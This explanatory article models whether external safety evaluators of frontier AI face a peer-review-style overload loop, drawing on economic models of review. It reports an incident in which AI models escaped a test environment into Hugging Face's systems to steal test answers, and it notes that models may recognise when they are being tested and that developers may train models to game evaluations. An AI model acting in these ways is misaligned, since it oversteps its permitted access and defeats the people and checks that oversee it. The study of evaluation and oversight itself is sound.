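# Do external safety evaluators of frontier AI models face the overload loop seen in peer review?

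## Peer review, external AI evaluation and the question of overload

In peer review, scientific journals ask researchers in the same field to judge a manuscript before the editors decide whether to publish it. The reviewers are usually unpaid. External safety evaluation is a newer practice in which people outside the company that built an AI model test it for dangerous abilities or check the company's claims about its safety. Both rely on a small number of experts with a growing workload. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) modelled how this can become a feedback loop in which overworked reviewers make more mistakes and those mistakes attract more submissions.

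Whether AI evaluators face the same loop depends a good deal on pay, and the comparison with peer review is weak here because only some evaluators are unpaid volunteers. Some people test AI systems in their own time or for the chance of a prize. But the best-known evaluators work for nonprofits, companies and government institutes that pay salaries, even where those bodies take no money from the company whose model they test.

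### The loop in a journal

An editor first decides whether to reject a manuscript or send it to reviewers. *Global Health Action at 15*, a health journal's account of itself, reports that the journal's editors reject about half of all submissions without review and that the journal accepts about a quarter of the total. Authors usually submit a rejected paper to another journal, where new reviewers start from nothing. *Desk Rejection Decisions*, by the editors of a public-health journal, estimates that this may double or even triple the burden on reviewers.

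Authors also do some of the sorting through self-screening, which means holding back work they expect to be rejected. A rejection wastes their time, so they have a reason to send only their best work to the most selective journals. Self-screening depends on accurate review, because an author who can't predict the verdict has less reason to hold anything back.

The overload loop follows from that. When submissions rise, editors must either ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less qualified ones, and reviews get less accurate either way. Decisions then become more random, which encourages authors with middling papers to submit, and submissions rise again.

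A village cake competition has three volunteer judges. If there are twenty cakes, the judges taste each one properly, and a baker with a dry sponge stays at home. If there are two hundred, they take one hurried bite of each, and luck decides many of the scores. The dry sponge now has a chance, so its baker enters it the next year, as do other people with dry sponges.

The loop also runs the other way: careful review discourages weak submissions, which leaves reviewers more time to review carefully. Bergstrom and Gross think it unlikely that peer review would unravel to the point where every author submits everything. In their account, the loop mostly worsens existing pressure and prolongs the effects of a sudden surge.

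The obvious remedy for overloaded peer review is to recruit more reviewers. Employers who are short of staff normally raise wages, but journals that rely on volunteers have no wage to raise. Bergstrom and Gross argue that if publishers could recruit enough good reviewers by paying them, review quality could hold steady while submissions grew, and the loop would break. They also warn that people who review out of duty may stop if they are offered low pay. Even so, they told UW News, the University of Washington's news service, that payment needs the least coordination of all the possible remedies, because one journal with a working scheme would put pressure on the others.

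### What external evaluators do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to models no more than a year behind the best. The developer is the company that builds the model, and an external evaluator is any person or organization outside that company that tests the model or checks the company's safety claims.

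Much of the work consists of capability tests, which measure what a model can do, especially what harm it could help someone do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods of the British government's AI Security Institute. Its staff run automated question sets, which another AI model grades against experts' marking schemes. They have the model work on its own through long tasks, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer. They bring in specialists to probe the model by hand, which is called red teaming. They also compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. The automated tests take few resources and cover a wide range of material. Red teaming takes so much expert time that the institute usually tries each scenario only once, so overload, if it occurs, should appear there first.

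In a recent example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that specialises in evaluating frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it in June 2026. It tested both the final version and one without the usual guardrails, and examined the model's raw written-out reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary.

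Other evaluators test safeguards, the protections a developer puts around a model to stop misuse or catch misbehaviour, by trying to break them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had fixed a weakness in that model's protections against misuse for hacking, but the AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. The public had only OpenAI's word for the fix. This failure differs from a tired reviewer's bad judgement because the outside check did not happen. Safeguards also include a developer's internal monitoring. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had stress-tested OpenAI's system for spotting misaligned AI agents inside the company and had found several new vulnerabilities.

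The form of external AI evaluation most like peer review is the review of a risk report, in which a developer explains how dangerous it believes its models to be, and why. The outside reviewer looks for flaws in the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns an Anthropic report of February 2026. For that review, the reviewers had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier review METR also interviewed key employees, whereas few journal referees get to question an author's colleagues.

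Evaluators have also begun to investigate incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days to steal the answers to a test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read the full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

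### Evaluation, audit and embedded access

Little of this work is auditing, although people often use that word for all of it. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. They define verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. In an audit, which is more demanding than either, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues add that auditing frontier AI requires deep and secure access to non-public information, while most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products.

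Evaluators have been careful to distinguish their work from auditing and certification. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight. AISI considered the science too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe. Journal acceptance is a kind of certificate that authors compete for, while an evaluation offers much less reward, which matters for the overload loop.

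A second distinction concerns timing and access. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It objects that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company uses the model internally, and that much depends on the company's own procedures, which no test of the model reveals. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Brundage and colleagues add that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

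An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first partners. How close these arrangements come to an employee's access is disputed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

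Embedding evaluators with a developer changes their workload as well as their access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) commits six people to OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is two person-years of work on one developer, which a count of models tested would not measure.

### Two different prices

"Paying for review" has one obvious meaning at a journal, but in AI evaluation it can mean either the wage an evaluator's staff earn or the fee a developer pays to have its model evaluated. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce declines any payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. The fee is therefore close to zero, but we can't infer from it what Transluce pays its own staff.

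Developers do offer fees. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, as direct payment or as free use of its models, and never makes it depend on the results, though some assessors decline (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). The usual worry is that an evaluator that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to upset that developer, and Brundage and colleagues want alternatives explored urgently.

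Wages and fees also affect different parts of the loop. Higher wages draw more people into the work, a remedy that volunteer-run journals lack. Higher fees make each evaluation more expensive for the developer and so might reduce demand, as a submission charge might at a journal. Fees can also fund wages, but an evaluator that refuses them on principle needs someone else to pay for growth when more models arrive.

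### Four claims to test

The overload loop combines four claims:

1. Demand for review rises.
2. A fixed pool of reviewers becomes less accurate under load.
3. Lower accuracy brings in more submissions.
4. Pay does not rise to enlarge the pool.

No study found so far tests the whole loop in AI evaluation, so the answer has to come from evidence about its parts, some of it from other fields. Evidence for some parts doesn't show that the whole loop exists. For example, if demand rose and tired evaluators made more mistakes, but those mistakes created no extra work, evaluation would be overloaded without being in a loop. That would still be bad, but extra staff would relieve it directly, and the mistakes would not push the load back up.

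Rising demand is the easiest of the four to believe. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026, and none before that. Legislation may increase demand further, since CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

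Findings from journals on how load affects accuracy are harder to apply to AI evaluators, because software does part of their work and does not get tired. The software does not replace experts, though, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

The link from lower accuracy to more submissions looks like the weakest part of the loop when applied to AI evaluation. An author submits a doubtful paper because publication is valuable and a careless reviewer might let the paper through, but a developer builds its next model whether or not the last evaluation was any good. The nearest equivalent is companies shopping around for a favourable auditor, which Brundage and colleagues want contract rules to prevent. Those companies would be looking for a lenient auditor, though, whereas in the journal model erratic reviewing is enough to attract more submissions.

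METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which sets it apart from a volunteer system. But this funding is not yet a wage signal, meaning a rise in reviewers' pay that draws more people into the work when reviewers are scarce. Funding can grow because funders are worried or because one organisation is good at fundraising, and it can stop growing while the queue of models gets longer.

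## The mathematical model of overload in peer review

Bergstrom and Gross adapted their model from the economics of research grants. In *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (2024), Adda and Ottaviani studied a funder with a fixed budget, a panel that judges applications imperfectly, and researchers who must decide whether applying is worth the effort. Adda and Ottaviani cite a survey in which American astronomers and psychologists spent an average of 116 hours preparing grant applications. An author considering a selective journal faces much the same decision, so Bergstrom and Gross could keep most of the mathematics and add the effects of a shortage of good reviewers.

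### One journal with limited space

The model has an elite journal and a mega-journal that publishes everything the elite journal doesn't. The mega-journal is only background, so "the journal" below means the elite one.

Every author has one paper. Its quality, θ, follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a paper at +1 is better than about 84% of the others. Nobody observes θ directly. The author has a private estimate, *X*, which is θ plus a random error. Reviewers give the paper a score, *Y*, which is θ plus a separate random error. The errors have standard deviations of σX for authors and σY for reviewers. σY is the review noise, and if it were zero, every score would equal the paper's true quality.

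Submitting puts a burden *c* on the author, which includes the work of preparing the manuscript and the delay in publishing elsewhere. Acceptance brings a reward *v*, the extra value of appearing in the journal now instead of in the mega-journal later. Only the ratio *v*/*c* matters. The journal has room for a share *k* of all the papers the community writes, and it accepts submissions that score at least *y*.

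The authors' decisions depend on the bar, which in turn depends on who submits. Two conditions define the model's equilibrium, where neither side has a reason to change.

The author's condition comes from ranking authors by how good they believe their own papers to be, from *q* = 0 at the bottom to *q* = 1 at the top. Write *a*(*q*) for an author's chance of acceptance. Submitting pays if the reward times that chance is at least the cost. Chances rise with *q*, so somewhere in the ranking is a marginal author, *q̂*, who only just breaks even:

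*a*(*q̂*) = *c*/*v*

If acceptance is worth five times the effort of submitting, an author who is indifferent between submitting and not submitting has a one-in-five chance of acceptance. More confident authors submit and less confident ones don't, so the review load *L* is 1 − *q̂*.

The journal's condition is that it fills its space:

∫ *a*(*q*) d*q* = *k*, with the integral running from *q̂* to 1

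The integral adds up every submitting author's chance of acceptance. If ten authors each have a 20% chance, the journal would publish two papers on average. This total has to match the space available. Adda and Ottaviani proved that exactly one combination of marginal author and bar satisfies both conditions, and that the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

### A worked example

Suppose the journal has room for 20% of papers (*k* = 0.2), *v*/*c* is 5, and authors and reviewers are equally fallible, with σX and σY both 1.

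An author has to forecast the score from an unreliable private impression, *x*. The best forecast is *x*/(1 + σX²), which here is *x*/2. The variance of the score around that forecast is (σX² + σY² + σX²σY²)/(1 + σX²), which here is 3/2, a standard deviation of about 1.22. An author's chance of clearing any bar can be calculated from the forecast and this standard deviation.

Finding the equilibrium starts with a guess at the marginal author. The bar is set so that this author's chance of clearing it is exactly one in five, and the chances of all the more confident authors are added up. If the total is above 0.2, too many authors are submitting, and the next guess should be a more confident author. The total equals 0.2 when about 55% of authors submit and the bar is 0.95.

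| Case | Authors who submit | Submissions accepted | Chance at the 90th percentile of confidence | Chance at the 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 55% | 37% | 49% | 22% |
| Review noise doubled (σY = 2) | 66% | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Relative reward doubled (*v*/*c* = 10) | 74% | 27% | 43% | 18% |

Doubling the review noise lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points for an author near the top and raises it by two for an author in the middle. It also makes submitting worthwhile for authors between about the 35th and 45th percentiles, who did not submit before. Doubling the relative reward attracts even more new authors because a smaller chance of success is now enough to make submitting worthwhile, even though almost everyone's chance falls.

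Competing for publication uses up much of the reward. The authors' combined costs are *cL*, and the combined value of the published papers is *vk*. The costs equal 55% of the value in the starting case and 66% with doubled noise. The reviewers' time is an additional cost.

### Why noisier review attracts more papers

Noise might discourage authors from submitting. It helps authors who expect to fall short of the bar, because a lucky score might get their paper accepted, but it hurts those who expect to clear it. Adda and Ottaviani show that if the bar is fixed, more noise can either raise or lower the number of applications. When errors are symmetric, as they are here, the result depends on whether the marginal applicant had less or more than an even chance of acceptance.

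A driving test has a fixed standard and no quota of passes. If examiners' marking became erratic, badly prepared learners would have more reason to book a test. But if a test were so expensive that only learners who were likely to pass booked one, erratic marking would discourage some of them from booking.

With a fixed number of slots, more noise always raises submissions. If the noise in the starting case doubles, the journal could keep the original marginal author's chance at one in five by moving its bar to 1.70. Every more confident author would then have a worse chance than before, because the score depends less on the paper and more on luck. The journal would publish only 16% of the community's papers and leave a fifth of its space empty. To fill that space, it must lower the bar to 1.50, and some authors who used to stay away then find it worth submitting.

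Adda and Ottaviani also found evidence of the effect among real researchers. The European Research Council divides its grant money among fields in proportion to the applications each receives. Before a reform in 2014, panels competed only with others in the same broad domain, such as the life sciences. Afterward, they competed with every panel. Adda and Ottaviani measured how noisy evaluation was in each field using reviewers' grades from the Research Council of Norway. After the reform, a field with one standard deviation more evaluation noise gained about 0.4 standard deviations in applications. Funding for the social sciences and humanities rose by 60%, while funding for the life sciences fell by 20%.

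This is good evidence that noisy reviewing attracts more applications, but the effect is probably smaller at a journal, because the council gives more money to a field that applies more, whereas a journal's space stays the same. We also can't tell from the reform whether more applications made the reviewing noisier, which is the other half of the loop.

### Closing the loop

So far review noise has been a fixed number. To close the loop, Bergstrom and Gross let it rise with the load, on the grounds that editors ask their most accurate reviewers first. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Will anyone review this paper?*, an earlier version of the work, give an illustrative rule:

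σY = 0.25 + √*L*

With *v*/*c* at 5, this rule gives almost the same result as the worked example. About 54.4% of authors submit, and review noise is 0.99. Now let the relative reward double to 10 and follow the consequences in rounds:

1. Authors respond to the larger reward while noise is still 0.99, and the share submitting rises to 73.7%.
2. The heavier load pushes noise up to 1.11, which raises the share to 76.2%.
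3. Noise creeps up to 1.12 and the share to 76.5%, where it settles.

The larger reward alone adds 19.3 percentage points, and the feedback adds another 2.8. Each round of feedback is about an eighth the size of the one before, so later rounds add almost nothing.

The loop would run away only if each round brought in at least as many extra submissions as the last. Bergstrom and Gross doubt that reasonable settings would produce this. In the worked example, noise would have to grow roughly as the fourth power of the load, so that 10% more submissions made reviews almost 50% noisier, compared with less than 4% under the illustrative rule.

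The share of authors who submit also has a ceiling of *k* times *v*/*c*, because nobody submits with a chance of acceptance below *c*/*v* and all the chances together can't exceed *k*. If acceptance were worth only twice the cost of submitting, the ceiling would be 40%, however erratic the reviewers became.

The loop also slows recovery from a temporary surge in submissions. The surge makes reviewing noisier, and the noise keeps submissions above their old level in the next round, with the excess shrinking each time. Bergstrom and Gross suggest that this may be why a reported change in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic has lasted so long, but they offer only an intuition, not a formal model of change over time. Under their illustrative rule, most of the surge disappears within one round. If 80% of authors submitted in one round, between 56% and 57% would submit in the next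 and about 55% in the one after, against a normal level of just over 54%. The loop could explain a slump lasting years only if rounds are long or noise responds to load more sharply than the rule assumes.

### More journals and repeated attempts

Because rejected authors can submit elsewhere, Bergstrom and Gross replace the single journal with several identical ones that split the same total space. Authors may submit to each journal once, lose *c* each time, and become more pessimistic with each rejection. The journals can't tell which papers other journals have already turned down.

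In the model's numerical example, splitting the space among more journals makes authors more selective about whether to submit. The total number of submissions still rises, because those who do submit can try several times. Resubmitted papers force every journal to be choosier, which produces more rejections and so more resubmissions. The journals end up publishing better papers, but authors and reviewers bear a greater burden. Noise in reviewing makes this worse, because authors learn little about their papers from an erratic reviewer's rejection and so have little reason to stop resubmitting.

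Suppose, as an extreme case, that authors know exactly how good their papers are and have unlimited journals to try. Only the best share *k* of authors submit, and they keep submitting until a journal accepts them. Every submitted paper eventually gets in, so reviewers only serve to reject papers often enough that other authors don't find it worthwhile to submit. When *v*/*c* is 5, the marginal author has a one in five chance at each attempt and needs five attempts on average, so four out of five sets of reviews on that paper end in a rejection that doesn't change whether it is eventually published.

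Real authors are less sure of themselves, but in a separate model, resubmission also adds a lot to the load. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, studied computer-science conferences that accept every paper above a chosen standard, however many there are. A patient author with a paper slightly below the standard can keep resubmitting until a set of reviewers happens to be generous. To keep such papers out, the conference has to demand higher scores than it wants. Good papers are then rejected more often too, and their authors resubmit them. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the official bar and the one that operates in practice the resubmission gap. The gap widens as reviewers become less accurate, authors more patient or the conference more prestigious. For a given quality of programme, a wider gap means more reviewing.

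Noise can therefore create work when space is fixed. It can also create work when the acceptance standard is fixed, provided that authors can resubmit the same paper and the reviewers' errors are independent each time.

Zhang and colleagues had already described the loop as a possible vicious cycle driven by resubmissions, though their model doesn't include the effect of workload on review quality.

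### Desk rejection and the shared pool of reviewers

A journal can protect its reviewers by rejecting weak papers before review. Bergstrom and Gross model the editor's first look as another imperfect score, and the editor sends a paper to reviewers only if that score is high enough.

In the cases that Bergstrom and Gross computed, which use the illustrative noise rule, desk rejection by a single journal benefits everyone. The journal publishes better papers, authors waste less effort on failed submissions, and reviewers have less to do. These benefits aren't obvious in advance, because an editor working alone presumably judges less accurately than one with reviews, and erratic decisions attract submissions. The benefits shrink as the editor's first look becomes less reliable.

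Competition between journals weakens this protection, because they draw on the same reviewers. A journal that sends out a doubtful paper gets the whole benefit of the review, but it uses up a good reviewer's time, which all the journals share. Each journal therefore desk-rejects too few papers. Ecologists have called this the "tragedy of the reviewer commons", by analogy with a shared pasture that herders ruin by each adding one more cow.

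Bergstrom and Gross set this out in a small separate model, which leaves out self-screening. Reviewers differ in how much their reports are worth to a journal. The worst have negative value, because the journal would do better to reject the paper unread than to follow their advice. A single journal works down from the best reviewer and stops when the next one would add nothing. When *J* journals share the pool, each gets a random draw from the reviewers in use, and together they stop at the load where

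*w*(*L*) + (*J* − 1) × *w̄*(*L*) = 0

Here *w*(*L*) is the worth of the last reviewer called on, and *w̄*(*L*) is the average worth of all reviewers called on so far. The second term vanishes when there is only one journal, so the last reviewer's worth is zero, but it dominates when there are very many journals, so the average worth is zero.

If reviewers' value is spread evenly from +1 for the best to −1 for the worst, a single journal uses the better half of the pool, two journals together use two-thirds, and four use 80%. With four journals, the total benefit that journals get from peer review is 36% lower than with one, although reviewers do 60% more work. Each editor is acting sensibly, and if only one used fewer reviewers, that would mostly leave better reviewers for the others.

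### Wages and other remedies

Journals could try to discourage submissions by charging fees or adding requirements, either of which would raise *c*. Bergstrom and Gross argue that fees select for authors whose institutions can pay them, and that burdensome requirements delay the publication of results. They also conjecture that a journal that raised *c* could lose its best submissions to competing journals and keep its worst. Having fewer competitors would matter most to weak authors, while strong authors would do well in a crowd anyway and might go to a journal with a lower *c*.

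That leaves wages as a way to break the loop. In the worked example, when the relative reward doubles, paying reviewers enough to hold noise at 0.99 keeps the share of authors submitting at 73.7% instead of 76.5%. Pay removes the feedback, but the larger reward still leads more authors to submit, so the journal needs 35% more reviewing than before and has to pay for it. If noise rose more steeply with load, pay would prevent a much larger increase in submissions.

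Bergstrom and Gross also worry that nonprofit journals would have to pass the cost of paying reviewers on to authors or subscribers. Another worry is that payment turns a favour into a commodity, probably permanently, so a journal that drove away dutiful reviewers with low pay might not win them back by going back to unpaid reviewing. Modest payments have sped up reviewing in recent trials, at least in the short run, but Bergstrom and Gross expect any workable scheme to take substantial trial and error. They suggest that journals run by scientific societies might keep their volunteers by cultivating a sense of shared responsibility.

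They also like the idea of substantial cash prizes for the most helpful reviews, though they conceded to UW News that editors could pick their friends as winners.

The remaining remedies reduce the amount of reviewing. Editors could decide on revised papers without sending them back to reviewers, which many journals now do at least once per paper. Journals could also pass on their reviews of a rejected paper so that the next journal needn't start again. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this for conferences and found that it reduced the load, sometimes only marginally, without lowering the quality of the programme. They also found that getting more than three reviews per paper rarely helped, while making each review more accurate often helped a good deal. This suggests that a journal with money to spend on reviewers would benefit more from improving its reviews than from adding more.

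Universities could reduce the pressure at its source by judging candidates for hiring and promotion on their best two or three papers instead of counting publications, as Bergstrom and Gross suggested in the UW News interview. In their paper, they also consider reducing *v*, the reward for publishing in selective journals. No institution can do that alone, and they are unsure whether it would benefit science, since those rewards also give researchers a reason to work hard and take risks.

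### What the model assumes

In the model, authors start with finished papers and decide only where to send them. Bergstrom and Gross regard this as perhaps their most substantial simplification. Real authors also decide how much work to put into a paper, and they put in less if they expect reviewers to miss its flaws or ask for a revision anyway. Careless reviewing could therefore lower the quality of papers as well as raise their number, but the model captures only the second effect.

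The model also assumes that authors correctly estimate their chances of acceptance. An author who overrates every paper will submit regardless of how accurate the reviewing is, so better reviewing does less to deter weak submissions. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, conferences faced a much worse trade-off between quality and workload when authors were unsure how good their papers were.

The loop depends most on the assumption that a heavier load makes reviews noisier. Bergstrom and Gross argue for this from the way editors choose reviewers, but they don't estimate the strength of the effect from data, and the square-root rule is only an illustration. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, assume a far stronger effect. In most of their analysis, noise varies with the eighth power of the load, so reviewing 10% fewer papers cuts noise by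 more than half, compared with about 4% under the square-root rule.

If the eighth-power rule held in the worked example, the loop would continue until everyone submitted. Tang and colleagues don't get this result because their model leaves out self-screening. They cite estimates of review noise at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025 to support a link between load and noise, but concede that limited data make the link hard to calibrate. An eighth-power link is hard to reconcile with the NeurIPS experiments, in which two panels of reviewers disagreed about as often after submissions had grown fivefold as before.

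The effect of extra submissions may also depend on how much reviewing capacity a journal has left. Feliciani, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review*, describe a model in which extra submissions improve a journal up to a saturation point and harm it after that. A journal with spare reviewers can benefit from having more papers to choose from, but the same increase can harm a journal whose reviewers are already at their limit.

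## What the model predicts when the thing reviewed is an AI model

The formulas in this section come from work on grants, conferences and patents, but the application of the overload model to AI evaluation and the numerical examples are original to this reference. Suppose a developer with a new frontier model can ask an external evaluator for a verdict on its safety. The parts of the journal model then correspond to parts of AI evaluation as follows.

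| Symbol | At a journal | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Quality of the paper | Safety of the model, or soundness of the developer's case that it is safe |
| *X*, with error σX | Author's private opinion | Results of the developer's own tests |
| *Y*, with error σY | Reviewers' score | External evaluator's finding |
| *v* | Extra value of the elite journal | Extra value of a favourable finding, such as permission to sell or customers' trust |
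| *c* | Preparing the paper and waiting | Staff time, delay, disclosure of secrets and any evaluation fee |
| *L* | Share of papers submitted | Evaluations requested in a period |
| Reviewer pool | Volunteers in the field | Staff of external evaluators |
| *k* | Space in the journal | No equivalent |

Some rows fit loosely. Evaluators rarely issue a pass or a fail today, so *v* is mostly the value of good publicity. It could grow if governments follow Brundage and colleagues, who want them to require audits when they buy AI systems and to settle whether insurers must cover AI risks. *L* is also a crude measure when one evaluation takes days and another takes months.

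Self-screening should matter at least as much for AI models as for journal papers. In an appendix, Bergstrom and Gross find that a journal benefits from strict self-screening when authors judge their own papers well, and from more submissions when reviewers are the better judges. A developer has its model's training records and months of internal tests, so it probably knows more about the model than an outsider with a few weeks of access.

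### No fixed number of places

The main mismatch is in the last row of the table. A journal with room for twenty papers publishes twenty, regardless of the quality of the submissions, but if ten developers ask for a safety evaluation, any number of them could get a favourable finding. The four "AI Assurance Levels" that Brundage and colleagues propose, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify, have no quota either. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception.

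In the journal model, noise in reviews always attracts submissions because the journal has a fixed space to fill. An evaluator has no fixed space to fill, so noise in its evaluations need not attract submissions.

A league table of developers would instead work like the schemes Adda and Ottaviani study, which reward a fixed share of applicants, such as the top 30%. If evaluation were perfectly accurate, developers who knew they were outside the top 30% would not apply. With fewer applicants there would be fewer winners, so the weakest of the remaining developers would stay away too, and so on until nobody applied. Adda and Ottaviani call this the paradox of relative evaluation, and some error in the judging is needed to avoid it.

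### A fixed pass mark

Suppose instead that the evaluator passes every model that scores at least *s*. From its own tests, a developer expects its model to score *m*. The actual score will differ from *m* because both the developer and the evaluator make errors, and *t*, the total noise, is the standard deviation of that difference. The developer seeks evaluation if *v* times its chance of passing is at least *c*. The developer who only just finds this worthwhile has an expected score of

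*m̂* = *s* − *t* × *z*(1 − *c*/*v*)

Here *z*(*p*) is the normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. Adda and Ottaviani derived this formula for grants, and Zhang and colleagues found an equivalent one for conferences.

With a pass mark of 1, doubling the noise moves the marginal developer as follows:

| Cost relative to reward | *m̂* when *t* = 1 | *m̂* when *t* = 2 |
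|---|---|---|
| *c*/*v* = 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.68 |
| *c*/*v* = 0.8 | 1.84 | 2.68 |

When evaluation is a small burden relative to the reward, noise in the results leads developers of less safe models to seek it too. If quality follows the same bell curve as in the journal model and developers know their own model's quality exactly, noise raises the share of models submitted for evaluation from 44% to 75%. When evaluation is a large burden relative to the reward, noise deters the developers of all but the very safest models, and the share falls from 3.3% to 0.4%.

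The effect changes direction at *c*/*v* = 0.5, where the marginal developer has an even chance of passing. Adda and Ottaviani found the same threshold for symmetric errors.

A fixed pass mark can make the loop stronger than it is at a journal. In the worked example for the journal, doubling the review noise raised the share of authors who submit from 55% to 66%. If the journal had kept its bar at 0.95 instead of raising it, that share would have reached 88%, and the journal would have had to publish 32% of all papers instead of 20%. Under Bergstrom and Gross's illustrative rule for noise, doubling the reward with a fixed bar raises submissions by about 26 percentage points directly and another 7 through the loop. When space is fixed instead, the increases are 19.3 and 2.8 points.

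So a good deal depends on whether *c*/*v* is above or below one half for a frontier developer. Zhang and colleagues offer a way to think about it, because in their model the only cost of trying is delay. Let an uncertified product be worth 1 and a certified one *V*, and let a product keep a share η of its value after one round of evaluation. Trying is worthwhile when the chance of passing is at least

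(1 − η)/(*V* − η)

which takes the place of *c*/*v*. If a certificate makes a model worth 50% more and a round of evaluation costs 10% of its value, a one-in-six chance is enough. If models go out of date so fast that a round costs half their value, the developer needs an even chance, and any further delay would make noise a deterrent.

Embarrassment pushes in the same direction. Adda and Ottaviani note that if rejection brings an extra loss *d*, the ratio becomes (*c* + *d*)/(*v* + *d*). With *c* at 1 and *v* at 5, a loss of 3 from a public failure raises the developer's ratio from 0.2 to 0.5. An evaluator that publishes its bad findings is therefore somewhat better protected against the loop than a journal, which keeps its rejections private.

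The rule of one half assumes that evaluators err equally in both directions, which is doubtful. An evaluator searching for a dangerous ability can easily miss it but will rarely find one that isn't there. Adda and Ottaviani point out that if errors can only help the applicant, noise raises applications however burdensome it is to apply. This asymmetry is probably the best theoretical reason to expect an overload loop in AI evaluation.

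The main reason to doubt that the loop would occur is that there may be few developers left to attract. In the example above, if a favourable finding is worth a hundred times the cost of evaluation, 91% of developers seek evaluation when *t* is 1. Doubling the noise can add at most the other 9%. The loop depends on developers holding back models that they could later submit for evaluation, and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

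### When the law requires evaluation

If a law requires every frontier model to undergo evaluation, developers don't choose whether to submit. Noise in the evaluations then doesn't change the evaluators' load, so the loop can't start, though the noise still does harm elsewhere.

Mu (2024), in *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review*, modelled a journal that charges nothing for submission, so that everyone submits. Authors choose how hard to work, and harder work makes a good paper more likely. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the journal accepts a good paper, *p*₀ the chance that it accepts a bad one, and *c̄* the average cost of effort. The share of good papers is then

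1 − *c̄*/(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Authors benefit from putting work into a paper only to the extent that the journal can tell good papers from bad. Suppose *c̄* is 0.2. If good papers have a 90% chance of acceptance and bad ones 10%, three-quarters of papers are good. If hurried reviewing changes those chances to 70% and 30%, only half are good. For AI, this implies that overloaded evaluators under a compulsory scheme would see the same number of models as before, but more of them would be unsafe because developers would have less reason to take care.

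Retests can restore some of the lost link between noise and workload. In Mu's model, authors can also pay to challenge a rejection and get a fresh review. If the price, as a share of what acceptance is worth, lies between a bad paper's chance of success and a good paper's, only authors with good papers will pay it. Suppose that half of all models are safe, that safe models pass 80% of the time and unsafe ones 20%, and that a retest costs half of what passing is worth. Retesting the safe models that failed then adds 10% to the load. If safe models passed 95% of the time, retests would add only 2.5%. Noise therefore adds some work, though not much, but if retests were free, every failed model would come back.

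Developers can also work on passing the test instead of on safety. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, study applicants who spend money to look qualified, as students do when they pay for exam coaching. This costs better applicants less, and the examiner sees only the noisy result. More accurate testing makes the spending less risky, so more unqualified applicants do it. When a test is already very accurate, making it more accurate leaves the examiner worse off.

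This reverses the link in the overload loop, since noise now discourages weak candidates from trying. The two models disagree because the score measures merit in Adda and Ottaviani's model and effort spent on the score in Si and Zhou's. An AI evaluation score could measure either. A developer that knows the questions could train its model to answer them safely without making it safer in general, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. Si and Zhou also find that the problem disappears if the examiner can commit in advance to a high enough standard.

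### When developers want credibility

A voluntary evaluation is valuable to the developer largely because other people trust it, so noise can reduce *v*. The journal model treats *v* as fixed, which is reasonable over a few years because a journal's reputation changes slowly.

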